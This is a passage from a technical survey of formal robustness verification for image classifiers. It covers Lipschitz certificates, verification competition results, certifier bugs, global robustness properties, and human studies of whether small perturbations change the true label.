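A Lipschitz certificate is a proof that takes little more time than classifying the image. It relies on a bound on the network's sensitivity, the Lipschitz constant, which is the greatest rate at which the output can change as the input changes. If the winning score leads by some margin, and the lead cannot shrink faster than a known rate, then

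certified radius = margin ÷ maximum rate at which the margin can change.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, compute the rate layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, which can stretch an L2 distance by at most a fixed factor, the matrix's operator norm. A ReLU never increases a distance, so the product of the layers' factors bounds the rate for the whole network. For the last layer, Tobler et al. use the difference between the weights of the two competing labels, since only the gap between the scores matters.

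In the small example, the first layer computes a + b and a − b, which stretches distances by √2. The last layer subtracts one result from the other, which can stretch them by another √2. The output therefore changes by at most √2 × √2 = 2 per unit of L2 distance, and the certified radius at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25. The nearest point where the output reaches zero is (0.5, 0.25), which is 0.25 away, so no larger radius can be certified.

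Certificates for ordinary networks are rarely this good. Multiplying the layers' factors usually gives a large overestimate of the network's Lipschitz constant, because the input that one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Brau and colleagues therefore recommend building every layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and training the network to produce large margins. If L is the constant for the whole list of scores, the certified L2 radius is the margin divided by (√2 × L). The √2 is included because the winning score can fall while its rival rises.

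The methods differ in what a good result establishes:

| Method | Good result | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD or AutoAttack | The attack finds no counterexample | No guarantee, since one may still exist |
| Adversarial training | More test images survive attack | No guarantee for any image |
| Interval or linear bounds | The lower bound is positive | Proof for the whole ball |
| Branch-and-bound | Every part has a positive bound | Proof for the whole ball |
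| Randomized smoothing | A large majority of noisy copies agree | A radius, at a stated level of confidence, for the smoothed classifier |
| Lipschitz certificate | The margin is large enough for the radius | Proof for the whole ball |

### What verifiers can handle

The competition shows what researchers want to prove and how much of it they can. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 round ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks, each a set of related problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors.

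The organisers describe 22 of the benchmarks in detail. Only six require just that an image keep its label under small changes to its pixels. Another four require stable answers under camera movement, under a learned model of slanted handwriting, when sentences are reworded, or when the network detects objects rather than labelling whole images. Two combine robustness with other properties. The remaining ten concern other properties, such as correct advice from an aircraft collision-avoidance network, power-grid predictions that respect physical limits, or a stable drone controller. Verification research therefore covers more than local robustness, though much of the work on image classifiers concentrates on it.

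The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to 138 million. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 problems for the largest network, VGGNet16, which classifies ImageNet photographs, but some of those problems let only one pixel change.

Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. One benchmark uses two vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. Their designers simplified them to make verification possible, and they classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The benchmark's radius is 1/255, an eighth of the usual one, and the designers removed images that PGD could attack successfully or whose robustness a basic method could easily prove.

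In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 transformer problems. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this benchmark is a weak test of whether such proofs are correct. It contains almost no known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always answered "robust" would get nearly full marks. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not expose such faults, and the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect.

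The organisers presented the 2026 results in Lisbon on 24 July. Thirteen tools competed on 30 benchmarks, 24 of them in the main track. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two months with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple solved 1,551 (46%) using only PGD and a quick bound. The proposers chose the problems and adapted them to suit current tools, so the 94% doesn't mean that verifiers can handle 94% of the networks that companies use.

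*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* speeds up the checking of a whole test set by analysing similar images together from an intermediate layer onwards. If the joint proof fails, the verifier separates the image most likely to be responsible and continues with the rest. This reduced the average time for a set of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images from 13 hours to 5.

### Current scores

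Provable accuracy on CIFAR-10 is much lower than the 75.28% that the most robust model in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison achieved under attack at 8/255. The table shows results for six networks that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained with MTL-IBP for the 2026 competition. He described the networks as state of the art and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet is a version of ImageNet with smaller images and only 200 classes.

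| Data set and L-infinity radius | Network | Correct, unaltered | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
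| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 8/255, the best attack-tested score is about 40 points higher than the best proved score in the table. The gap seems to come mainly from training a network that a verifier can analyse, which also lowers accuracy on unaltered images to 57%. Weak proof methods explain little of it, because the verifier left only 1.34% of images undecided for the standard network. That network's true robust accuracy is therefore between 35.49% and 36.83%. For the network that scored 75.28%, the attacks give only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

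At 2/255, the limits of the verifier matter more. The standard network has the higher proved accuracy, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 66.04% to 72.62%, and the wide network's anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%. The wide network may be the more robust one.

Better methods may not bring these scores close to 100%, because some researchers predict a ceiling on robust accuracy.

### When the certifier is wrong

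Even when a certification method is proved correct, a bug in the program that implements it can make its results wrong. Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in a published Lipschitz certifier by Leino and co-authors, each of which could make it certify inputs that were not robust.

One flaw made the certifier miscalculate the Lipschitz constant for networks with small weights. To exploit it, Tobler and his co-authors trained an ordinary MNIST network with no special robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. These changes cancel out, so the network's answers stayed the same, but the certifier calculated a constant that was far too small. It reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at an L2 radius of 1.58. The researchers then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682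 of the certified images. Someone could use the same method to publish a vulnerable network with a false certificate of robustness.

Another flaw made the certifier accept, at any radius, every input whose scores were all equal. Such an input is on the decision boundary, where the true radius is zero, and an attacker who knows the network's weights can search for one by gradient descent. The third flaw was that, because of limited numerical precision, the certifier rounded the Lipschitz constant down to zero for networks with extremely small weights, which implies that no change to the input could change the scores.

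The design itself also had a weakness, because Leino and his co-authors estimated each layer's stretching factor by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. If the iteration stops early, the estimate is too small and the certified radius is too large. In the small example, an estimate of 1 instead of 2 would give a radius of 0.5, twice the true distance to the boundary.

Tobler and his co-authors wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool that checks programs against a mathematical specification. Their program calculates safe upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants once, then uses them to check each output. It uses exact fractions, which avoids the rounding flaw. Dafny checked the code itself, so the guarantee no longer depends on a programmer having translated the mathematics into code correctly. They acknowledge that some rounding issues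 remain outside the part they verified.

General-purpose verifiers make mistakes too. In 2026 the organisers recorded incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools. α,β-CROWN had one and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Agate had 955, mostly because a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it reported.

Rounding can even make it unclear whether a property holds. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer but not on another, because the two rounded differently. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds its results. For 2026 the organisers fixed the software that checks counterexamples and stopped using borderline counterexamples to overrule another tool's proof. In the longer term, they want every verifier to output its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it.

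## What do results at checked inputs say about unchecked ones?

As Katz and colleagues acknowledged, even a correct proof of local robustness covers only one ball around one input. The right radius also differs between inputs. An image deep inside its class's region should tolerate large changes, but one near the border with another class may need to tolerate only tiny ones.

Katz and his co-authors found that robustness varied between inputs to a network for avoiding aircraft collisions. They took five arbitrary inputs and tested whether any of the network's scores could change by as much as a set limit within a ball of the same radius around each. The network passed at three inputs when the limit was 0.01, at four when it was 0.02, and at all five when it was 0.03. The slowest of these proofs took more than ten hours on one machine. A verifier can also search for the largest radius at which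 the network passes for a given input, but that radius applies only to that input.

### Why the property cannot hold everywhere

Local robustness can't be required at every possible input, because no useful classifier could meet that requirement. Suppose a classifier labels one CIFAR-10 image "cat" and another "truck", and someone blends the first image into the second in 32 equal steps. Colour values range from 0 to 1, so none changes by more than 1/32 in a single step, which is just under 8/255. The label must change from "cat" to something else during at least one step. The images before and after that step are within 8/255 of each other but have different labels, so the property fails at both.

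A smaller radius only makes the blend take more steps. The argument requires two labels and an input space without gaps, so that a path connects any two inputs. Boetius and Leue (2023) state in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that if the label stays the same within every ball, the network must give all inputs the same label. Requiring robustness at every input therefore leaves only constant classifiers, which are useless.

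The failures in this argument may be harmless. An image halfway between a cat and a truck looks like a double exposure, and a camera is unlikely to produce one. If the decision boundary passes only through such blends, the property can still hold at every real photograph. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that two inputs with different labels must be more than 2ε apart for a classifier to be locally robust at both. Otherwise the point midway between them would lie in both balls and need both labels. At the usual radius, photographs of different things must differ by more than 16/255 in at least one colour value, and almost any two photographs do.

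So a classifier could be locally robust at every image that matters. The difficulty is that nobody can list those images in advance.

### How much do the balls cover?

MNIST has 60,000 training images. Suppose a verifier proved local robustness at all of them with an L-infinity radius of 0.3, which is far larger than is usually possible to verify. Each ball covers at most 0.6 of each pixel's range, so it fills at most 0.6⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, of the 784-dimensional cube of possible images. All 60,000 balls together fill at most about 10⁻¹⁶⁹ of the cube.

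This calculation overstates the problem, because almost every point in the cube looks like television static. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) uses the term "data manifold" for the inputs a network will receive in operation, and describes this idea as crucial to most attempts to define correctness. Real digits occupy a tiny part of the cube, and the balls might cover that part well. A better test is to count how many new digit images fall inside the balls.

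In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found that verified balls around the training images covered 0% of the MNIST test images. Even the closest pairs of images of the same digit had an L-infinity distance well above 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. Larger balls would not solve the problem, because they would contain adversarial examples. In one case, the training image closest to a test image of a 1 had an altered copy, only 0.2 away, that the network classified as an "8". The test image was much farther away than that, so any ball around the training image that reached it would include the counterexample.

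The choice of norm contributes to this result. MNIST pixels are mostly either ink or blank paper, so widening a stroke by one pixel changes at least one pixel from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The L-infinity distance between two images that look almost the same can therefore be close to its maximum. The 0% figure shows that proofs at training images don't cover new handwriting, but MNIST networks still classify nearly all of it correctly.

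### Regions defined by neurons instead of distance

Geng and his co-authors proposed a different kind of region. A ReLU neuron is on when its output is positive and off when it is zero. They ran every training image of one digit through a network and recorded which neurons were on. They listed the neurons that were on for at least 99% of the images and those that were off for at least 99%. They call this list a neural activation pattern. An image follows the pattern if every neuron on the list is in its listed state.

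A verifier can then try to prove that every possible input that follows the pattern gets the label "1". This proof doesn't need a reference image or a radius. The pattern also makes verification easier, because a ReLU whose state is fixed is linear, so the verifier doesn't have to split it into cases.

The proof succeeded for the digit 1 on a network with four layers of 256 neurons. In the test set, 959 of the 1,135 images of a 1 (84%) followed the pattern. The paper's summary gives this figure for MNIST, although it applies to only one digit and one network.

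The 99% threshold is a compromise. Lowering it adds neurons to the list, which makes the pattern harder to follow:

| Agreement needed to list a neuron | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern for 1 (of 1,135) | Images that follow their own digit's pattern (of 10,000) | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 99% | 959 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 95% | 456 | 2,924 | 1 |
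| 90% | 126 | 778 | 0 |

At 100%, nearly every image of a 1 follows the pattern, but so do some adversarial examples, and the proof fails.

CIFAR-10 was harder. No pattern existed at the 100% threshold, so Geng and colleagues combined looser patterns with balls. They took seven images for which a small ball was known to contain a counterexample, and used the verifier to try to rule out one particular wrong label for each. This succeeded for three of the seven at a radius of 0.12 with a 90% pattern. Geng and colleagues describe this as verifying a radius ten times larger. The larger balls still contain the counterexamples, but the new property excludes them because they don't follow the pattern.

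A more basic weakness is that the pattern comes from the network it is supposed to check. In an ordinary epsilon-ball, a person has labelled the image at the centre, and the ball is small enough that the label should still apply. A region defined by a pattern has no such justification. It may include unrecognisable images, and the proof shows only that the network labels them "1". Suppose a network has learned to recognise ships by the water around them. Its pattern for "ship" would depend on water, and a verifier might prove that every input that follows the pattern gets the label "ship", including photographs of empty sea.

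*Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) makes a similar criticism, preferring specifications that apply to more than one network and that people can check against what they know about the task. An expert can confirm a photograph's label by looking at it, but can't tell from a list of several hundred neurons whether every matching image is a 1. Geng et al. show some test images that follow the wrong digit's pattern, and argue that a person would agree with the network rather than the official label. These images help explain some of the 24 mismatches at the 99% threshold, but they don't independently check the rest of the region.

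Later work made the patterns cover more images. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed neurons from the list one at a time and kept each removal if the verifier could still complete the proof. For the digit 1, this reduced the list from 745 neurons to 491 and raised the share of test images that followed the pattern to 98.6%. The shares for 0 and 4 were 98.8% and 97.5%. Each search took more than 700 runs of the verifier, while removing neurons in random groups took about 30 and still covered roughly 93% to 94% of the images. The same paper puts the original method's coverage for the digit 1 at 70%, not 84%, so the figures seem to depend on details of the set-up. Balls with a radius of 0.2 again covered no test images.

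These proofs still apply only to small networks. The researchers could not run verification on VGG-19, a large ImageNet classifier, so they estimated patterns and tested them with attacks. On average, a pattern covered about 40% of the training images in its class, and none of the adversarial examples followed the pattern of the original image's class. This is weaker evidence than a proof, particularly because the attacks were designed only to change the label, not to preserve the pattern as well.

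### What an average can support

A test set can support a claim about new images, just as a poll can support a claim about people who weren't interviewed. Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as a probability for a randomly drawn input, and the score on a test set estimates that probability.

For example, Kaulen's standard CIFAR-10 network was correct and provably robust at 8/255 for 35.49% of 10,000 test images, with a sampling error of about one percentage point either way. If new images come from the same source, the verifier should succeed on about 35% of them too, but an operator has to run it on each one to find out which.

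If a network passes at all 1,000 inputs in a random sample, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, since a network with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing every time. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million checks without a failure. These calculations also assume that later inputs are drawn at random from the same source as the sample. An attacker who can choose which image to alter will choose one where the network is weak, so a low average failure rate offers little protection. A later section covers inputs from a different source.

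The estimate also applies only to the network tested, not to others trained the same way. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports a gap of 83 percentage points between the best and worst proved robustness among ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed. The spread was smaller when the experiment was repeated on a task from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, detecting frost in images of Mars. There, the standard deviation in proved robustness was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius, while accuracy varied by only 0.2 points. A company that retrains its network, even on the same data, therefore needs to verify it again.

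Training ten networks with different seeds and keeping the most robust one would help the company only if that network also did well on other images. To test this, the researchers split each set of 100 test images in half and compared the networks' scores on the two halves. For MNIST, the correlation was at least 0.966, so a network that did well on one half almost always did well on the other. For the Mars images, the correlation ranged from 0.311 to 0.834.

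The MNIST result suggests that picking the best seed is sound, at least when the new images resemble the old ones, although the researchers conclude that it is not. The weak correlations for Mars may come partly from the small samples. Each image in a set of 50 counts for two percentage points, and at the radius with the weakest correlation, the networks' overall scores had a standard deviation of only 5.9 points. Choosing a network on one set of images and reporting its score on another would avoid the main statistical objection.

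### Stable is not the same as correct

Researchers know the right label of every test image, so they can leave wrong predictions out of their counts. An operator usually doesn't know the right label of a new image. Some methods can certify the prediction for a new image within a fraction of a second, so new images don't have to go unchecked, but a certified prediction may be stable and still wrong. Brau and his co-authors note that certifying correctness would require the true label at the time of use, which no current method comes close to providing.

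Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this distinction undermines much of the security value of certificates. A certificate is a lower bound on the distance from an image to the nearest input with a different label. Researchers often describe it as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which assumes that the starting image is unaltered and its label is correct. If an attacker has already altered the image, the nearest input with a different label might be one that the classifier labels correctly.

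The two-input classifier from the first section, with the score 3a − 2b − 0.5, illustrates this. At (0.6, 0.4) the score is 0.5 and the label is correct. An attacker who can change each input by 0.15 moves the point to (0.45, 0.55), where the score is −0.25 and the label is wrong. The new point is 0.05 from the boundary, so the operator receives a valid certificate of radius 0.05 for the wrong label. Cullen and his co-authors conclude that the existence of a certificate doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the input.

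But the size of the certificate can still be useful. Suppose the operator knows that no attacker can change an input by more than 0.15, and accepts a label only if its certified radius is at least 0.15. The altered point fails this test. If a point passes, the attacker moved it by no more than its certified radius, so the classifier would have given the original input the same label. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate gives this protection when the attacker's limit is known. This protection doesn't help if the classifier was wrong about the original, and it depends on a limit that a real attacker may not respect.

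Cullen and his co-authors also warn that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to look for adversarial examples, which makes the search easier. They recommend restricting access to people the operator trusts. They also fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections. They agree in principle that partial protection is better than none, but think false confidence could outweigh the benefit. They support this prediction about how people will behave mainly by comparison with privacy technology, not with evidence from operators who use certificates.

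### Global robustness

Some researchers have tried to replace separate checks at chosen inputs with a single property of the whole network. The boundary argument rules out the simplest version, so each proposal has to allow some exceptions. Katz and his co-authors proposed limiting how much any score may change between two nearby inputs, instead of requiring the same label. The scores can then shift gradually from "cat" to "truck" without violating the property. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, object that limiting changes in the scores doesn't establish whether the label will change, which is what users of a classifier want to know.

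#### Letting the classifier abstain

Leino and his co-authors add an output that lets the classifier abstain. Their version of global robustness requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same label, unless the classifier abstains on at least one of them. A gradual blend from a cat image to a truck image must then pass through a band of abstentions wide enough that no input labeled cat is within ε of one labeled truck.

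To decide whether to abstain, the network uses a Lipschitz certificate. It compares the winning score with

rival's score + (rival's maximum rate + winner's maximum rate) × ε.

Suppose the winning score is 5, the closest rival's score is 3, and neither can change by more than 4 per unit of distance. The gap between them can then shrink by at most 8 per unit of distance, so the expression is 3 + 8ε. If ε is 0.2, it equals 4.6, which is less than 5, so the network gives its answer. If ε is 0.3, it equals 5.4 and the network abstains. Whenever the network answers, it is locally robust at that input with radius ε. Any two inputs with different answers must therefore be more than 2ε apart, so using ε/2 in the expression is enough to guarantee global robustness for ε.

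A network that checks each input as it arrives largely solves the problem of unchecked inputs. Leino and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, while randomized smoothing took more than ten hours.

Training for certification reduces accuracy. A network with ordinary training classified 85.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The version trained for certification would have classified 77.0% correctly if it had never abstained, but it abstained on nearly a quarter of those and gave a correct, certified answer for only 58.4% of all the images. The L2 radius was 36/255, or about 0.14, less than a third of the radius RobustBench uses. A network could meet the definition by always abstaining. An attacker who stays within the limit can't replace one label with another but may still be able to make the network abstain, which could be harmful if someone needs an answer.

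#### Exempting uncertain predictions

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use the network's confidence instead. Many classifiers convert their scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and confidence here means the highest of those probabilities. The property requires that

for all x and x′: if x′ is within ε of x and the confidence at x is above κ, then x and x′ have the same label.

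Inputs close to the boundary are allowed to violate local robustness as long as the network's confidence there is no higher than κ (kappa). The verifier cannot handle the exponentials used to convert scores into probabilities, so Athavale and co-authors approximate the conversion with 35 straight-line segments and account for the error.

The experiments used networks with up to 50 neurons and four data sets about people. One network predicts whether a credit applicant in Germany is a good or bad risk. For this network, the verifier found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved the property at thresholds above 0.75, even for large ε. For the other three networks, it proved the property at every threshold above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less.

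These proofs are hard to interpret without knowing how often the networks' confidence exceeds the threshold. A network that is never more than 75% confident automatically satisfies the property at 0.75. If ε is large enough to make every input a neighbour of every other, the property can hold only if the network never exceeds the threshold or always gives the same label. With only two labels, confidence is never below 0.5, so a threshold just above 0.5 exempts hardly any inputs. The boundary argument then applies almost in full, and a network can pass only if small changes to its numerical inputs almost never switch the label. These networks may pass because they are so simple. The German credit network was right only 71% of the time, and the proof applies equally to its correct predictions and its mistakes.

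The same method can find problems that checks at selected inputs might miss. Athavale and his co-authors tested whether a network's prediction of reoffending would change if only a person's ethnicity changed and the other details stayed nearly the same. The verifier found such cases even among predictions with more than 99% confidence. It ruled them out only above 99.9%, and proving this took almost three hours.

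#### How far can sampling mislead?

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure a network's confidence as the gap between its highest and second-highest scores. They look for the smallest gap above which a given kind of change to the input can never alter the label. Their program computes upper and lower bounds on this threshold and tightens them. One test covered every image that an MNIST network labelled "2", and the change was a black square of 3 by 3 pixels at the centre that might turn the label into "3". The program found the exact threshold within the three-hour limit. Estimates based on sampled images were about a third as high, so a user who relied on them would have trusted some predictions that the black square could change.

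Across all their experiments, the program showed that the threshold was on average at least nine times as high as checks on images from the data set suggested. This is the most direct evidence here that results at checked inputs can mislead about unchecked ones, but it probably overstates the practical danger. The program searches every possible image, including meaningless noise, and the worst cases may be images that no user would submit. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen acknowledge this, and explain that restricting the search to meaningful images would require a formal definition of them, which generally doesn't exist.

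Proving global properties of an existing network also remains slow. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) reports that earlier verifiers for the confidence-based property could handle networks of at most tens of neurons, and presents a faster method. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) addresses global robustness with the splitting technique that works well for local proofs. For now, an operator who wants a guarantee for every new input to a large image classifier will usually have to train the network with certification in mind, as Leino and his co-authors did, and accept that the network will often give no answer.

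## Does a small change in the numbers always keep the right label?

The epsilon-ball property gives every point in the ball the original image's true label. This assumes that changes within the ball preserve the label, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls a "subtle underlying assumption." *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts a change as adversarial only if the true label stays the same, but verifiers and benchmarks don't check whether it does.

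### Two kinds of error

A classifier makes a sensitivity error when altering an image it labels correctly changes its label but not the true one. Most of the literature on adversarial examples concerns these errors. If the alteration instead changes the true label to another class and the classifier's label stays the same, the classifier has made an invariance error. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a handwritten 3 that turns into a 5 when 20 pixels change. A network that still labels the image "3" passes the robustness test even though that label is now wrong.

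If both labels change together, the classifier is right but fails the test, like the perfect classifier near a true border.

A proof of local robustness rules out sensitivity errors inside the ball. If the ball contains an image with a different true label, the proof also implies an invariance error.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which searching for one kind of error misses the other. The task is to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. Each point has 500 coordinates, but the classifier uses only 490 of them to measure the distance from the centre. It still gets nearly all test points right, because the ten ignored coordinates usually add little to the distance.

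An attacker can cause an invariance error by pushing an inner point out to the larger sphere along the ten missing coordinates, because the classifier still labels it "inner". An attacker can also cause a sensitivity error by sliding an outer point around its own sphere until much of its length lies in those coordinates, which changes the classifier's label to "inner". Someone who looked only for sensitivity errors would find none on the inner sphere and conclude that the classifier was flawless there.

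### Why no radius removes both

Tramèr and colleagues argue that this problem affects any norm that doesn't match human judgement about which images are alike. In one example, they replace the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change of L2 size 19. Random noise of the same size is invisible. A radius below 19 excludes this noise, so the network may make a sensitivity error on it, but a radius of 19 or more requires the network to label the picture of a pineapple "goldfinch".

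The argument against too large a radius is the stronger one, because every network that has the property then makes the error. If the radius is too small, the network may still classify the noisy image correctly, but the property no longer requires it to.

Could a better measure of distance solve the problem? Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if, from any image, every image with the same true label is closer than every image with a different one. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. The idea of the proof is short:

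- Given an aligned distance, store one example of each class and label any new image by its nearest stored example. Alignment guarantees that the stored example of the right class is the nearest, so this classifier never errs.
- Given a perfect classifier, define the distance between two images as 0 if it gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned.

Anyone with an aligned distance would therefore not need the network. But local robustness requires less than alignment. Under an aligned distance, every picture of a cat is closer to every other picture of a cat than to any picture of a dog. A ball is sound as long as the true label doesn't change inside it, and a small enough ball around a clear photograph meets that condition under any of the usual norms. So the lemma allows a safe radius, but not one that also covers every harmless change.

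### Testing the assumption on people

Tramèr and colleagues tested how often the true label changes inside the balls that researchers use for MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training set for a nearly matching image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then changed the test image's pixels to bring them as close to that match as the L-infinity limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

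Forty human judges classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new one. At a radius of 0.3, which Mądry and colleagues used to train their MNIST network, the label changed for 21% of the digits altered automatically and 26% of those altered by hand. At 0.4, it changed for 37% and 88%. It changed for none of the unaltered digits.

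A change of 0.4 is probably so damaging because it can remove most of the contrast between ink and paper. White ink has a value near 1 and black paper a value near 0, so the change can bring them to about 0.6 and 0.4, which leaves a fifth of the contrast. At 0.5, every ball contains the same plain grey image, so no network can be robust at two digits with different labels.

The researchers then tried a certified network, whose designers had proved that it kept the correct test label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human judges 63% of the time (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the handmade examples, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but it covered the original labels, which the judges often no longer accepted after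 the changes.

These two scores depend more on the radius than on the particular network. People kept the original label for about 63% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones, so a classifier that never changed its answer would score about the same, and any network that is robust at a radius of 0.4 must do roughly as badly.

An undefended network agreed with the new label on 33% of the digits that people relabeled at radius 0.3, while the robustly trained network of Mądry and colleagues agreed on none. This sample is small, at about 21 digits, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks at radii up to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the training radius rose. Even networks trained for radii below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended one.

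A network trained at a radius of 0.2 also made more invariance errors than the undefended network at 0.3 and above, even though it had almost no resistance to ordinary attacks at those sizes. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images helped, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended one. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), which studies large changes that leave a network's label the same, calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes helps against them.

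Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a network can ignore such visible changes and still score well on ordinary digits by relying on features that are predictive in the data set but not in general. For example, the number of bright pixels is generally a poor indicator of whether a shape is an 8, but it is a fairly good one within MNIST, where every digit is centred and cleaned. Changes of up to 0.4 hardly affect this count. The test set contains few shapes halfway between two digits, so a network that relies on such a feature loses little accuracy.

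The MNIST results are good evidence that the mechanism exists. MNIST's pixels are nearly black or white and its classes are well separated, which should make it the easiest case for a pixel-based distance. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only image task on which networks were robust at large radii. But the MNIST radius of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, so the MNIST percentages are weak evidence of how often labels change in colour photographs. The natural-image examples that Tramèr and colleagues collect from other work all use changes larger than 8/255. In one, a change of 16/255 gives a cat the look of a patterned shower curtain. In another, changes of 25/255 reliably fool people on CIFAR-10.

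### CIFAR-10 at the usual radius

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied CIFAR-10 at 8/255 itself. They trained networks of many sizes on synthetic images of varying quantity and quality, then fitted a formula to the results. The formula predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, regardless of computing power. Their best network reached 73.71% robust accuracy, a record at the time, and labelled 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. The best model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison has a robust accuracy less than two percentage points higher.

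To test whether wrong labels could explain the ceiling, three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that the network had misclassified. The average human accuracy across all 10,000 attacked images was 90.46%, assuming people would classify the other 7,371 correctly. The paper concludes that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their original label.

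That figure is probably too high, because it includes ordinary human mistakes. The judges also misclassified some of the unaltered versions, and their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions. People often disagree about CIFAR-10's tiny photographs. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) reports that labels from single crowd workers are wrong for about 17–18% of the unaltered training images.

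Bartoldson and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which counted an image as valid if two of the four judges, or one person with high confidence, gave the original label. By this test, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. For 39% of these, most of the judges made the same mistake as the network, which suggests the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. The others were unclear. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%.

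The study used only three human judges, all of them authors. It also covers only the images on which the network changed its answer, so it measures how often the benchmark penalises a reasonable answer. The balls around the other 7,371 images may contain pictures with a different true label. If so, the network's unchanged answer on those pictures would be an invariance error that the benchmark counts as a success.

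*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes two more cases at 8/255. The attacks turned a house into a road and the sea into a mountain, according to both the classifier and a lecture audience choosing from a short list of labels. Two selected images can't show how common this is, but they show that a perturbation of 8/255 is sometimes enough to change the right label.

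### Which changes affect people?

The assumption of a constant label seemed safe because people ignore most small changes. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that whether it holds depends heavily on how one looks for the changes. They altered animal photographs by attacking either an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one, then showed each image for a fifth of a second to some of their 119 participants, who chose from nine categories.

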